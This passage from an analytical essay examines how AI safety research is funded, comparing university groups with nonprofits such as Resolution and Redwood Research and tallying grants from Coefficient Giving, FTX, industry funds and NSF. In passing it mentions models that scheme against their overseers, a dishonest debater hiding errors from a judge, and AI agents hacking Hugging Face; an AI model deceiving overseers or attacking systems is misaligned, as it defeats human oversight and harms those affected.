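The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs, and hardly anyone knows what the right inputs are. If only 1 percent of present safety work carries over, the estimate of 135 falls to about 14. The 2020 argument was made with high confidence that academia's contribution was notable, but low confidence in the particular numbers. It was also deliberately cautious in some ways, leaving out academics in other fields and advantages of universities such as experienced supervisors and influence over policy.

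Critics mostly accepted that academia was large and that some of its work was relevant, but they disagreed about how much that work was worth. One thought that alignment needs sustained attention from people trying to solve it, and guessed that the dedicated community had done about 70 percent of the valuable work despite its small size. He also doubted that senior academics would help much as supervisors, since he thought most of those advising safety students had not thought well about long-term alignment. Another suggested that doing research for unrelated reasons might reduce its usefulness by only 10 percent, or by as much as 98 percent. A 98 percent discount would reduce the 135 to about 14.

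A different objection was that nearly every cause benefits from research in neighbouring fields. Universities employ many people who study animals, for example, but that doesn't mean animal welfare gets plenty of attention. This objection seems right, and it weakens the claim that AI safety deserves less priority than other causes, but it doesn't show that the academic work is useless. The more worrying objection is that academic AI research may speed up capabilities at least as much as safety, in which case a large academic contribution could do harm as well as good.

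The 2020 argument also predicted that academia would probably do more safety research over time and eventually dwarf the dedicated community's contribution. One critic strongly agreed, but only if the prediction included industry, and thought it plausible that academia would never get involved. The conference counts support the 2020 prediction, since papers with no link to the organised field rose from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026, but they don't settle how valuable the work is. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which presents a database of nearly 4,000 papers, reports the impression that most of them weren't substantive. On this account, academics write novel papers to win citations and good jobs, and reducing the risk of catastrophe is a side effect at best. This is the view of a former quantitative trader who had recently entered the field, so it shouldn't carry too much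 weight. But it is consistent with interpretability being the largest category in the conference count, with 657 papers, since interpretability offers an almost endless supply of publishable questions about how models work.

Even if the 2020 estimate is correct, it provides little evidence about whether university alignment groups had enough resources. To avoid double counting, it includes places such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in the dedicated community, perhaps a third of which worked at universities. Its figure for the academic contribution covers only the work of people outside that community.

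### From papers to resources

A rise in papers also doesn't require a rise in funding. A professor's five students might have switched in 2023 from image recognition to studying how people trick chatbots into breaking their rules. If each publishes one paper a year, the annual count of safety papers rises by five with no change in the professor's budget. Conversely, an alignment group that receives a large grant might spend two years on one ambitious experiment and publish less than before.

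If each of the 999 papers in 2026 took one student-year, at the $66,000 to $93,000 in the earlier overhead example, the work would have cost $66 million to $93 million. The estimate is crude because some papers take much longer, some come from companies, and students cost less in many countries. But it suggests that universities devote substantial resources to safety in the broad sense, mostly through ordinary stipends, fellowships and grants that surveys of AI safety funding would miss. However, a professor can't use another department's stipends to hire an engineer for an alignment project.

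The papers' topics give a better idea of what academics can do with their resources. After interpretability, the largest categories in the three-conference count are alignment training (457 papers), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Researchers can do much of this work on open-weight models of modest size. There were 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming (models that deceive their overseers in pursuit of hidden goals), 9 on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and 3 on biological risks. Silva found even fewer papers on these four topics, 28 out of 2,182 at ten conferences, partly because Silva's figures stop at 2025.

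These are some of the subjects that people worried about advanced AI care about most. The gap is in conference papers from every kind of institution, including companies with plenty of money, so it doesn't show that universities can't afford to study them. A lot of safety research comes out as preprints, technical reports and blog posts, and may never be submitted to a conference. The count would miss both a university group that posts its control research online and one that gave up on control for lack of compute.

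## The case for funding work outside universities

A donor could accept that universities write most AI safety papers and still give most of the money to other organisations, if an extra dollar buys more useful alignment research there. A nonprofit can often start sooner, gather more experienced people in one place and pay them better. Its staff don't have to lecture or supervise theses, and the donor may have more say over what the money pays for.

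The largest test of this idea is Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues founded in 2026. Irving had been chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch in June under the organisation's first name, Sequent. Its founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small organisation working on alignment theory. They hoped to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. By 10 July, according to Pirate Wires (2026), Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million: $108 million firm, and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. The firm commitment alone is nearly ten times the $11 million that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI received for five years in 2021.

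Resolution wants the money to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the companies. It is looking for principled reasons, including mathematical proofs, to expect that AI systems will stay aligned once they are more capable than people. Irving thinks the companies do hardly any theory of this kind. Resolution also plans to use AI models for much of its theorem proving and experiments, so it needs a lot of compute as well as staff.

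### Speed

Resolution describes much of the existing theory and careful experimental work as happening "at academic speed or in small nonprofits", while companies build more dangerous systems much faster. It argues that the results of this work may therefore come too late. It still expects great research to continue in universities, and its launch announcement accepts that academia is the best place to tackle some problems.

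How much this matters depends on when very capable AI arrives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving defended his view that superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he accepted that it could take ten. An American student who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish in about 2031. If Irving is right, a donor should focus mostly on people who can already lead research, though training students looks like a much better use of money if he is wrong by a decade. Students also do research before they graduate, so a university grant could be worthwhile even if he is right.

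Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives similar reasons for making larger and faster grants. Coefficient Giving values money that organisations receive now more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It is uncertain how quickly AI will develop, but thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if progress were slow.

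Resolution's grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient approved another grant 12 days after the first conversation, this one for $10 million towards an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. These speeds reflect the funder's process more than the recipients' nonprofit status. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and Coefficient could presumably decide on a university grant just as quickly. The extra delay at a university tends to come afterwards, when administrators have to accept the money and the group has to hire people under the university's rules. In an extreme case, the Future of Humanity Institute needed 308 emails for one small grant.

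Big grants to a few organisations also save the funder time. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on what it can do, and investigating one grant of $160 million probably takes much less work than investigating 160 grants of $1 million. That is a good reason to prefer nonprofits that can use large sums, but it has little to do with who does better research.

### One large team

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. David Bau's interpretability group, one of the larger university groups in McAleese's 2025 headcount, had 12. Resolution thinks size helps because researchers with different specialities need to talk often. Two organisations that exchange ideas every six months do so six times in three years, while colleagues who meet every week do so about 150 times.

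Research on debate, a proposed way of training AI systems, can require expertise from more than one field. In debate, two systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge picks the winner. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy, but this is useless if ordinary training never leads the systems to be honest. Whether it does is a question in learning theory, which usually requires different researchers.

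Irving also described experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The researchers kept finding and fixing flaws in the method until they got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the mistake in it. This problem is easy to describe in theory but still has no good solution. Resolution wants to reproduce this quick alternation between experiments and theory on a larger scale.

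Anthropic makes a similar case in its job adverts, where it predicts that the most important AI research will be "big science" and describes itself as one team working on a few large projects. A professor's group can't easily work this way, because each doctoral student needs a separate piece of research for a thesis.

There isn't much evidence yet that large teams do better at alignment theory. By Resolution's own account, none of the existing theory nonprofits has affected how deep learning works at the frontier, and Resolution is too new to have a record. Redwood Research, a more experimental nonprofit, is a stronger example of what groups outside universities can do. Coefficient credits it with pioneering AI control, a subject with only 9 papers in the three-conference count. When AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two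 main outside investigators, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It's hard to know whether a university group could have done as well with the same money. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

A large organisation can also make serious mistakes. Resolution thinks safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few ideas, and it worries that its own research could do the same. It therefore plans to give a handful of research directors wide freedom over their topics and hiring. This is similar to a university department, except that the directors share a budget and a purpose.

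### Pay

The argument about pay is the easiest to check. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, an advert for jobs in Berkeley, offers between $236,000 and $930,000. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) offers $124,200 to $156,000 for AI safety research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The lowest salary in Resolution's advert is about 50 percent above the highest in the university's, for work in the same city. The difference is smaller for people who work elsewhere. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists remote engineering posts at Resolution from $141,000, which is within UC Berkeley's range.

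Resolution pays $451,000 to someone who can lead a large, loosely defined area of research. The same money would fund almost seven student-years at $66,000 each, the cost in the earlier overhead example. Seven students may well produce more papers than one senior researcher, but they can't replace someone who knows which problems are worth working on. Irving found that the AI Security Institute could hire talented junior people much more easily than senior ones, which suggests that experience is scarcer than talent.

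However, high salaries don't create experienced researchers. Some of Resolution's hires will come from AI companies, whose offers of shares it can't match. Those hires are a clear gain for work outside the companies. Others will come from universities and other nonprofits. Resolution admits that by recruiting the same people as everyone else, it may worsen the shortage of researchers able to found new organisations.

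### The dispute over benchmark grants

Donors who care about safety usually don't want to pay for more capable AI. In 2024 this reluctance led to a complaint about grants to two professors.

The grants came from a programme that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, had opened in November 2023. It paid for benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, for measuring what AI agents can do. Agents are systems in which a language model takes actions such as editing files or using a web browser. Open Philanthropy awarded $25 million in total. At least $5.4 million of that went to universities, including $2,937,000 to Stanford for a cybersecurity benchmark and $863,143 to Princeton for one on AI research and development.

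In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, Effective Altruism Forum user defun (2024) objected to two other awards, worrying that money for reducing AI risk was going to people whose main work increased it. One was $1,045,620 to Princeton, dated May 2024 in Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*, for a benchmark under Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. The other was $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon for a project under Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company developing an open-source programming agent.

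The funder had anticipated this. Its rules excluded projects mainly about designing better agents but allowed some incidental improvement, because testing a benchmark requires a reasonably good agent. At the programme's webinar, Max Nadeau said the funder expected most of the effort to go into measurement. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggest keeping some benchmarks private and give the presenter's view that the benefits of most benchmarks outweigh the acceleration.

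Before opening the programme, the funder surveyed 47 senior people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI, and 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive about the programme or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. This is decent evidence that the programme wasn't reckless by the standards of the field, but the survey came before the funder chose recipients. One respondent who leaned positive said that funding a $5 million run to train frontier models in many game environments would be bad, but that smaller experiments were probably fine.

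Forum users gave mixed replies to the complaint. One argued that it can make sense to pay people for useful work even if they also do harmful work, especially when the funder can easily check the result, as it can with a benchmark. The same user was mildly sceptical of these grants, suspecting that the benchmarks would be underwhelming. Another thought the two grants might make safety more attractive to academics, and that $1.5 million was probably too much for one new researcher but almost certainly worth it for ten.

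The Princeton group's later work partly answers the complaint. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, is a set of 619 programming tasks that involve images. The group adapted its own agent for the tasks and gave one version extra tools for viewing web pages. That version solved 12.2 percent of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 12.0 percent for the basic version, and 11.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 12.2 percent for the basic version. The direct gain in capability was therefore tiny, and the main product was the benchmark. But the paper recommends ways to design agents that work across more programming languages, and any public benchmark gives developers a target. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also produced a public benchmark, *TheAgentCompany* (2024), with Open Philanthropy's support.

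This episode is a weak argument against funding universities in particular. A nonprofit would also have needed a capable agent to test the same benchmark, and the programme accepted applications from nonprofits too. A nonprofit can make safety its only purpose, whereas a donor can't control how a professor spends the rest of their time. But a project grant can specify the product more precisely than a grant for a whole organisation. Princeton had to deliver a benchmark of a certain kind, while Resolution's directors can choose among many lines of research. The conditions on Resolution's last $52 million concern its hiring and compute, not its choice of topics.

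### What universities offer in return

The best argument for universities is that they train the researchers other organisations hire. Resolution, for example, asks applicants for a doctorate or a record of rigorous research, and doesn't currently plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring. It worries that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and would like to see something like postdoctoral posts for them. Fellowships such as MATS also train people, but a few months can't replace a doctorate for someone who wants to prove new theorems.

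Universities also publish openly, and students need publications to get jobs. Nonprofits have more freedom to keep dangerous results private, or to spend two years on something that produces no papers. The difference may be modest in practice, because Resolution intends to publish quickly and openly by default after checking for possible misuse. It launched too recently to judge whether it will keep to this.

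A stronger argument for universities is that they can tolerate long or unpopular projects. Sumio Watanabe, a professor in Tokyo, worked on singular learning theory for years before anyone applied it to AI safety. Timaeus later built its alignment research on this mathematics. In the 2020 argument about academia's contribution, one participant expected people with academic freedom to make progress on fundamental questions by luck. They also thought that only the engineers building an advanced system could make it safe, just as the Wright brothers couldn't have told anyone how to make a modern jet safe. If so, universities are a good source of basic ideas but are poorly placed to make advanced systems safe.

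Academic freedom has limits, though. Tenure protects a professor but not the postdocs and engineers a large project needs, and a university can close a whole group, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply singular learning theory to alignment at Timaeus.

A university group can draw on more than one donor. *SWE-bench Multimodal* received money from Open Philanthropy, Oracle and the US National Science Foundation, and the researchers ran their experiments on Princeton's servers. *TheAgentCompany* acknowledges only a grant from Open Philanthropy, so an individual academic project can depend on one donor as much as a nonprofit can. But the professors behind these projects keep their university salaries, while Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now.

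Coefficient itself relies on more than one fortune. Cari Tuna, who started it with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025. This makes a sudden loss of money less likely, but the same staff still choose most of the grants. Resolution hopes to add other funders and expects a wave of new donations, some from the OpenAI Foundation and some after Anthropic sells shares to the public. That money could make Resolution less dependent on Coefficient, but it could also make more of the field dependent on wealth from AI companies, a problem universities would share if they took the same money.

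### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values and forecasts, especially how soon superintelligence will arrive. The rest depends on facts that people can check, including who got the money and whether universities' share of it shrank. Government funding also matters, because a small philanthropic share would do less harm if public science agencies made up the difference.

The case also depends partly on whether compute limits university groups' research. Access to models could be a separate limit. Resolution expects that companies may share their most advanced models only with outsiders who have strong security, which a large organisation can afford more easily than a professor. Shared computing facilities might weaken the case for concentrating money in a few nonprofits, but only if alignment researchers can get enough time on them.

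## How much philanthropic money reached universities

Philanthropists have probably paid for most of university alignment groups' work. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, donors such as Open Philanthropy fund most of the well-known academic groups, and ordinary research grants contribute less than one might expect. A change in a few donors' priorities can therefore matter more to an alignment professor than to most computer scientists.

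Universities seem to have received about 30 percent of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety funding in 2022, and about a third of the 2024 grants it had made public. Their share of everything the funder now counts as AI safety spending was much smaller in 2024, probably 6 to 15 percent. That share has probably fallen since, although the dollar amount may have risen. These estimates are rough because many grants are never made public and the funder's totals cover different things in different years.

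### The grants of 2021 and 2022

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI received $11 million in 2021, an average of $2.2 million a year over five years. That would pay for about 33 students at $66,000 a year each. The grant should run out in about 2026.

Smaller donors also liked university groups at the time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly gives small grants to individuals and new projects, supported a new academic safety lab that year. The reason given in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) was that a lab would attract promising junior researchers to safety and change how more senior ones think.

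Open Philanthropy paid some doctoral students directly through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) records about $1.84 million over five years for eleven students. The three previous classes, of eight, ten and four students, cost about $5.6 million altogether. The 2022 class cost Open Philanthropy less per student, partly because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid half the cost of five of its students.

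Of these students, Maksym Andriushchenko now leads the alignment group in Tübingen, and Adam Gleave went on to co-found FAR.AI, a nonprofit that itself makes grants to academics. Two others were studying under David Krueger, then a new professor at Cambridge, so the fellowship also helped him build a group.

The 2022 class may have been the last. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's page about that class linked to the three earlier classes and to no later one, but this is weak evidence that the programme has ended.

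The fellowship was small compared with another set of grants from April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists $14.5 million in awards and names 24 recipients, 19 of them at universities or similar institutes. Recipients included Sam Bowman, Roger Grosse and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. Others, such as David Blei at Columbia and Chelsea Finn at Stanford, were better known for other work in machine learning. The grants therefore supported people already working on alignment and also brought mainstream academics into the field.

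For one recipient, David Bau of Northeastern University, the first award led to others. Later in 2022 he received another $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting language models. In May 2024 he received $1,095,017 more, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which pays for many of the grants.)

### What happened to FTX's grantees

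In 2022, universities could also apply to the FTX Future Fund, a large donor backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February and closed in November, when the exchange went bankrupt. The *Overview* estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety by August, more than twice as much as Open Philanthropy's April awards. That total included $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory.

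FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and many grantees had to return money they had received after 11 August. American bankruptcy law makes payments from the 90 days before a filing especially easy to recover. It also allows recovery of gifts up to two years old if the donor was already insolvent. A university paid in the spring was therefore safer than one paid in September, but could still lose the grant.

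Levine's grant dates from the earlier period. It is unclear whether Cornell had received the full $1.5 million by November, or whether it later returned any. A grantee could lose money without returning any, because a bankrupt donor doesn't pay the remaining instalments. The *Overview* warns that its $32 million figure may be too high for this reason.

For universities as a whole, the loss of future grants probably mattered more than the recovery of old ones. If the fund had kept up the pace of its first six months, it would have given AI safety around $60 million a year. But Levine's grant was only about 5 percent of the total, and he is the only professor among the *Overview*'s examples of recipients, so nonprofits may well have lost more than universities.

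### A shift towards benchmarks

Open Philanthropy remained the largest donor, but its public grants for technical safety fell. A late-2024 tally of its database put that year's total at $28 million, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding evaluations and benchmarks, the total had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022.

The fall was probably smaller than this. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the year had two months left and that some approved grants weren't yet on the website. The tally also left out a separate budget, from which the funder paid for a lot of training and recruitment. Professors who won two-year grants in 2022 were still spending them in 2023 and 2024, so their funding was steadier than the award dates suggest.

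Universities received at least $7.5 million of the benchmark programme's $25 million, or about 30 percent. That includes the $5.4 million for Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) records another $2,077,350 for a test of how well agents carry out cyber operations. Stanford also received $880,000 for a benchmark of how well language models generate research ideas.

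There was much less for other academic work. The identifiable university grants of 2024 that weren't for benchmarks come to about $2.2 million:

- $1,095,017 for Bau's interpretability research at Northeastern.
- $885,000 over two years for safety research and field-building at the University of Texas at Austin, led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, as Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research* records.
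- $266,805 for Carnegie Mellon to build a database of the ways people use language models, according to Open Philanthropy (2024).

On the same basis, universities received about $13.8 million in 2022. The list is certainly missing some 2024 grants, but they would have to be large to close the gap with 2022. A professor who could build a good test for AI agents had a decent chance of support in 2024, while one who wanted to study alignment theory or training methods had fewer sources of support.

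### Companies and smaller foundations

OpenAI announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023. The programme covered interpretability and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and it was open to academic labs, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals. It is unclear how much went to universities, but even the full $10 million would be less than Open Philanthropy's awards of April 2022. OpenAI has since given money to the British government's Alignment Project.

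Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, with help from philanthropists. It had just over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received more than $5 million in total. Four were universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Toronto and the University of Illinois. If their grants were of average size, the four universities received a little under $2 million in total.

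Most of that university work is about misuse. Caltech's project is on detecting biological threats, while Morgan State and Illinois are studying AI in cybersecurity. Toronto's project, on how groups of AI systems respond to punishment for breaking rules, is closer to alignment. Apollo Research, a nonprofit at the time, received the award for work on detecting models that scheme against their developers. The fund had to change managers in 2025, when the Meridian Institute, its previous manager, began to close down. The Forum, an industry body, now manages the remaining money and plans to spend it on narrow, urgent projects.

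The Future of Life Institute supports people earlier in their careers. Its Vitalik Buterin fellowships pay doctoral students and postdocs to work on existential risks from AI. The institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to the *Overview*, so the programme is unlikely to be small for lack of money.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses more on academics than any other large AI safety donor. In 2025 it gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects, an average of $370,000. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026) describes two of its 2026 funding calls. One offered up to $5 million, and possibly more, for research on understanding and controlling frontier systems, and the other $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and correct deceptive behaviour in language models. Three Ohio State professors had already won $500,000 for safety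 research, and a colleague had won $92,364. The foundation's safety spending may reach about $20 million in 2026.

Some donors fund a single topic. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) gave New York University $150,974 for Eugene Vinitsky's work on helping AI agents adapt to new teammates. This would pay for a little over two student-years, which would help an existing group but couldn't sustain one on its own.

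A professor can apply to several of these programmes, and one who works on cybersecurity and alignment could reasonably try most of them. But their budgets are small compared with Coefficient's. By one count, the main funders of AI safety gave roughly $550 million in 2025, with about 70 percent coming from Coefficient and about 2 percent from Schmidt Sciences. That total counts some money twice because funders give to each other. Still, Coefficient's choices clearly have the largest effect on how much philanthropic money universities receive.

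### The $40 million call of 2025

Coefficient made its biggest open invitation to academics in early 2025. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research in 21 areas, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could begin with a 300-word summary and expect an answer within two weeks. A decision on a full proposal was supposed to take about two months.

Unusually, the start-up packages were open to people still looking for a faculty job, as well as to new professors. Coefficient Giving encouraged people to apply even if they might go into industry instead. An offer of research money could make a university job more attractive while a young researcher was choosing between the two. I think this is one of the more sensible responses to the brain drain, since it addresses the lack of equipment and staff as well as pay. It isn't clear how many packages the funder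 awarded.

The call also held new research organisations to a higher standard than other applicants, which favoured people who already had a university post. By 2026 the funder had become much keener on new organisations, and it launched Project Tailwind to find and pay people who wanted to start ambitious safety projects.

Awards to individual university teams are fairly modest. In December 2025, Pascal Poupart of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton received $412,500 over two years to improve the safety of systems that coordinate several AI agents (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025). Their method learns from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, so it can pick up unwritten rules. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, received $1.65 million over three years for work linking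 AI safety to computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve (Longterm Wiki, *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety*). Ohio State's faculty have together received over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving.

| Recipient | Year | Grant | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2021 | $11,000,000 | 5 years | $2,200,000 |
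| David Bau, Northeastern | 2022 | $562,128 | 2 years | $281,000 |
| Tarsney and Knox, Texas | 2024 | $885,000 | 2 years | $443,000 |
| Scott Aaronson, Texas | 2025 | $1,650,000 | 3 years | $550,000 |
| Poupart and Ganapathi, Waterloo and Carleton | 2025 | $412,500 | 2 years | $206,000 |

The grants to Bau, Tarsney and Knox, and Aaronson each provide at least as much per year as the $220,000 to $420,000 in outside money that a typical computing professor spends, so they are good grants by ordinary academic standards. But the Waterloo and Carleton award would pay for only about three students at $66,000 a year each, leaving nothing for the postdoc or computing.

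### What the big totals include

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The *Overview*'s figure of $46 million for 2023 isn't comparable with Coefficient's totals, and putting it at the start of this series would make spending seem to have grown almost fourfold in one year. The *Overview* counted published grants on risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy recorded many of its grants for training and recruitment under a different heading. Coefficient's totals include field-building and security, as well as grants that weren't yet on the website at the time of the counts. For 2024, the one year with both kinds of figure, the tally of published technical grants came to $28 million,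 while Coefficient reports $168 million, six times as much.

The 2025 total also depends on which grants are counted. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes fellowships with the funder, puts the technical team's grants that year at over $150 million, about 43 percent of the $351 million. Another count reached about $400 million because it included grants for AI policy. An alignment professor can compete for some of the technical money but has little chance at a grant for recruiting students into the field or protecting a company's model weights.

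Measured consistently, Coefficient's total still doubled between 2024 and 2025, and it is forecast to nearly triple in 2026. University groups could therefore receive more money every year even as their share falls.

### Estimating the universities' share

The public grants database lists the recipient, topic, date and amount of each published grant. Adding up its university grants can't give a reliable share for 2022, 2024 or 2025, because unpublished grants are missing and the published ones don't match the funder's totals. The estimates below add up the university grants that can be identified individually and compare them with the best available total, so most of the university amounts are minimums.

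I counted three items for 2022. The April awards totaled $14.5 million, and 19 of the 24 recipients were at universities, so an equal split would give universities $11.4 million. The fellowship adds $1.8 million and Bau's second grant $0.6 million, which brings the total to $13.8 million. I estimated the 2022 total for all technical safety from 2024 grants. In 2024, about $9 million of published technical grants weren't for evaluations. If that was 80 percent less than in 2022, the 2022 figure was about $45 million.

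The nine university grants identified so far for 2024 total $10.6 million. The $28 million tally of published technical grants predates the December grant to Texas, so the comparable university total is $9.7 million.

In mid-2025, Open Philanthropy listed its 25 newest AI grants, with available dates running from December 2024 to May 2025. Seven went to universities, accounting for $13.0 million of the $29.6 million total. Both figures include Aaronson's $1.65 million, an amount the list left blank.

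| Period | University grants | Total for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $13.8 million | $45 million (technical safety, inferred) | 31% |
| 2024 | $9.7 million | $28 million (published technical grants) | 35% |
| 2024 | $10.6 million | $168 million (technical, security and field-building) | 6% |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | $13.0 million | $29.6 million (25 AI grants, including policy) | 44% |
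| The same, without policy and economics at universities | $4.0 million | $29.6 million | 14% |

The 2022 share is sensitive to the figure of "about 80 percent". A fall of 75 percent would raise the share to 39 percent, and a fall of 85 percent would lower it to 23 percent. That range includes the 35 percent for 2024, so universities' share of published technical grants may not have changed, although the kind of work they were paid to do did.

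The last two rows differ so much because of two grants. Oxford received $5.4 million for its AI Governance Initiative, and MIT received $3.6 million to study trends in AI and their effects. Neither grant supports a university alignment group, so although universities did get 44 percent of the money, that figure is a poor guide to how such groups were doing. The sample of 25 is also so small that one more large grant could change the result considerably.

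The 6 percent estimate for 2024 is too low because it assumes that universities received none of the unpublished money. If 43 percent of the $168 million went to technical work, as in 2025, and universities received 35 percent of that, the same share as of the published grants, they got about 15 percent of the total. The true share is probably between 6 and 15 percent, unless universities received a lot of field-building money.

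Universities' share for the whole of 2025 is harder to bound. The identifiable technical grants to universities total $3.6 million, or 1 percent of $351 million, but they leave out nearly everything from the $40 million call. If universities had won all $40 million, their share would have been about 12 percent. Universities surely won less than that amount because nonprofits could also apply, but the funder had said it might spend substantially more than planned.

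The database also lists some university money under the names of other organisations. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a programme that supports academics and independent researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. One grant funds Nicholas Tomlin's work at Berkeley on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI. This is a serious omission, because if all $12 million had gone to universities in 2024, their share of the $168 million would have been 7 percentage points higher. Smaller sums pass through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university groups with expenses. In September 2024 it received $30,000 for MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. Open Philanthropy also put $5 million into a National Science Foundation programme, and researchers received that money as part of a government grant.

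The largest known grants for 2026 all went to recipients other than universities. Besides the money for Resolution and Redwood Research, Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI. The three add up to almost $300 million, compared with an expected total of just over $1 billion. Giving universities 10 percent of that total would take $100 million, or about 240 grants the size of the one to Waterloo and Carleton. In 2025, Coefficient published 226 AI grants to recipients of every kind. A few very large university grants would be a more realistic way to reach $100 million, but none have appeared so far.

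## Government science funding for safety research

University alignment groups rely on a few donors, and steady public money would make them less vulnerable if a donor changed its mind. The sums wouldn't have to be large. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of American computer science, spends about $1 billion a year on the field, according to the *Overview*. One percent of that, $10 million, would roughly equal Open Philanthropy's identifiable technical grants to universities in 2024.

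In 2023 NSF started a safety programme of almost exactly that size. Most of the money went to research on robots, vehicles and other automated machines, and little went to alignment.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $10 million a year for two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million total, so the public share was about $15 million. Professors could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or $1.5 million over four years for projects that included experiments on a real system. At the $93,000 per student-year in the earlier overhead example, $800,000 pays for almost three students for three years.

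The programme's rules, as written, allowed for alignment research. They listed a system "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which is a fair description of misalignment, and they invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. They also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance, which should reassure people who worry that academic safety grants speed up capabilities.

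Other rules suited alignment research less well. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out studies of how people trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Every proposal also had to define a safety property for the whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how to test or prove it. This is fairly easy for a drone that mustn't hit the ceiling but much harder for a chatbot that is supposed to be honest, because nobody has a precise definition of honesty that a program could check.

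In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects for a total of $10.9 million and published a summary of each. A team at the University of Virginia planned to generate rare but realistic road scenarios that make self-driving software fail, then use them to improve the software. Princeton researchers were designing a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when it is about to do something unsafe. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley were working on power systems.

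Only two of the 11 grants were clearly about generative AI. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended in both the near and the long term. UCLA and the University of Illinois were developing ways to check and constrain what a model generates, partly to align it with human values. If the two grants were of average size, they totalled about $2 million.

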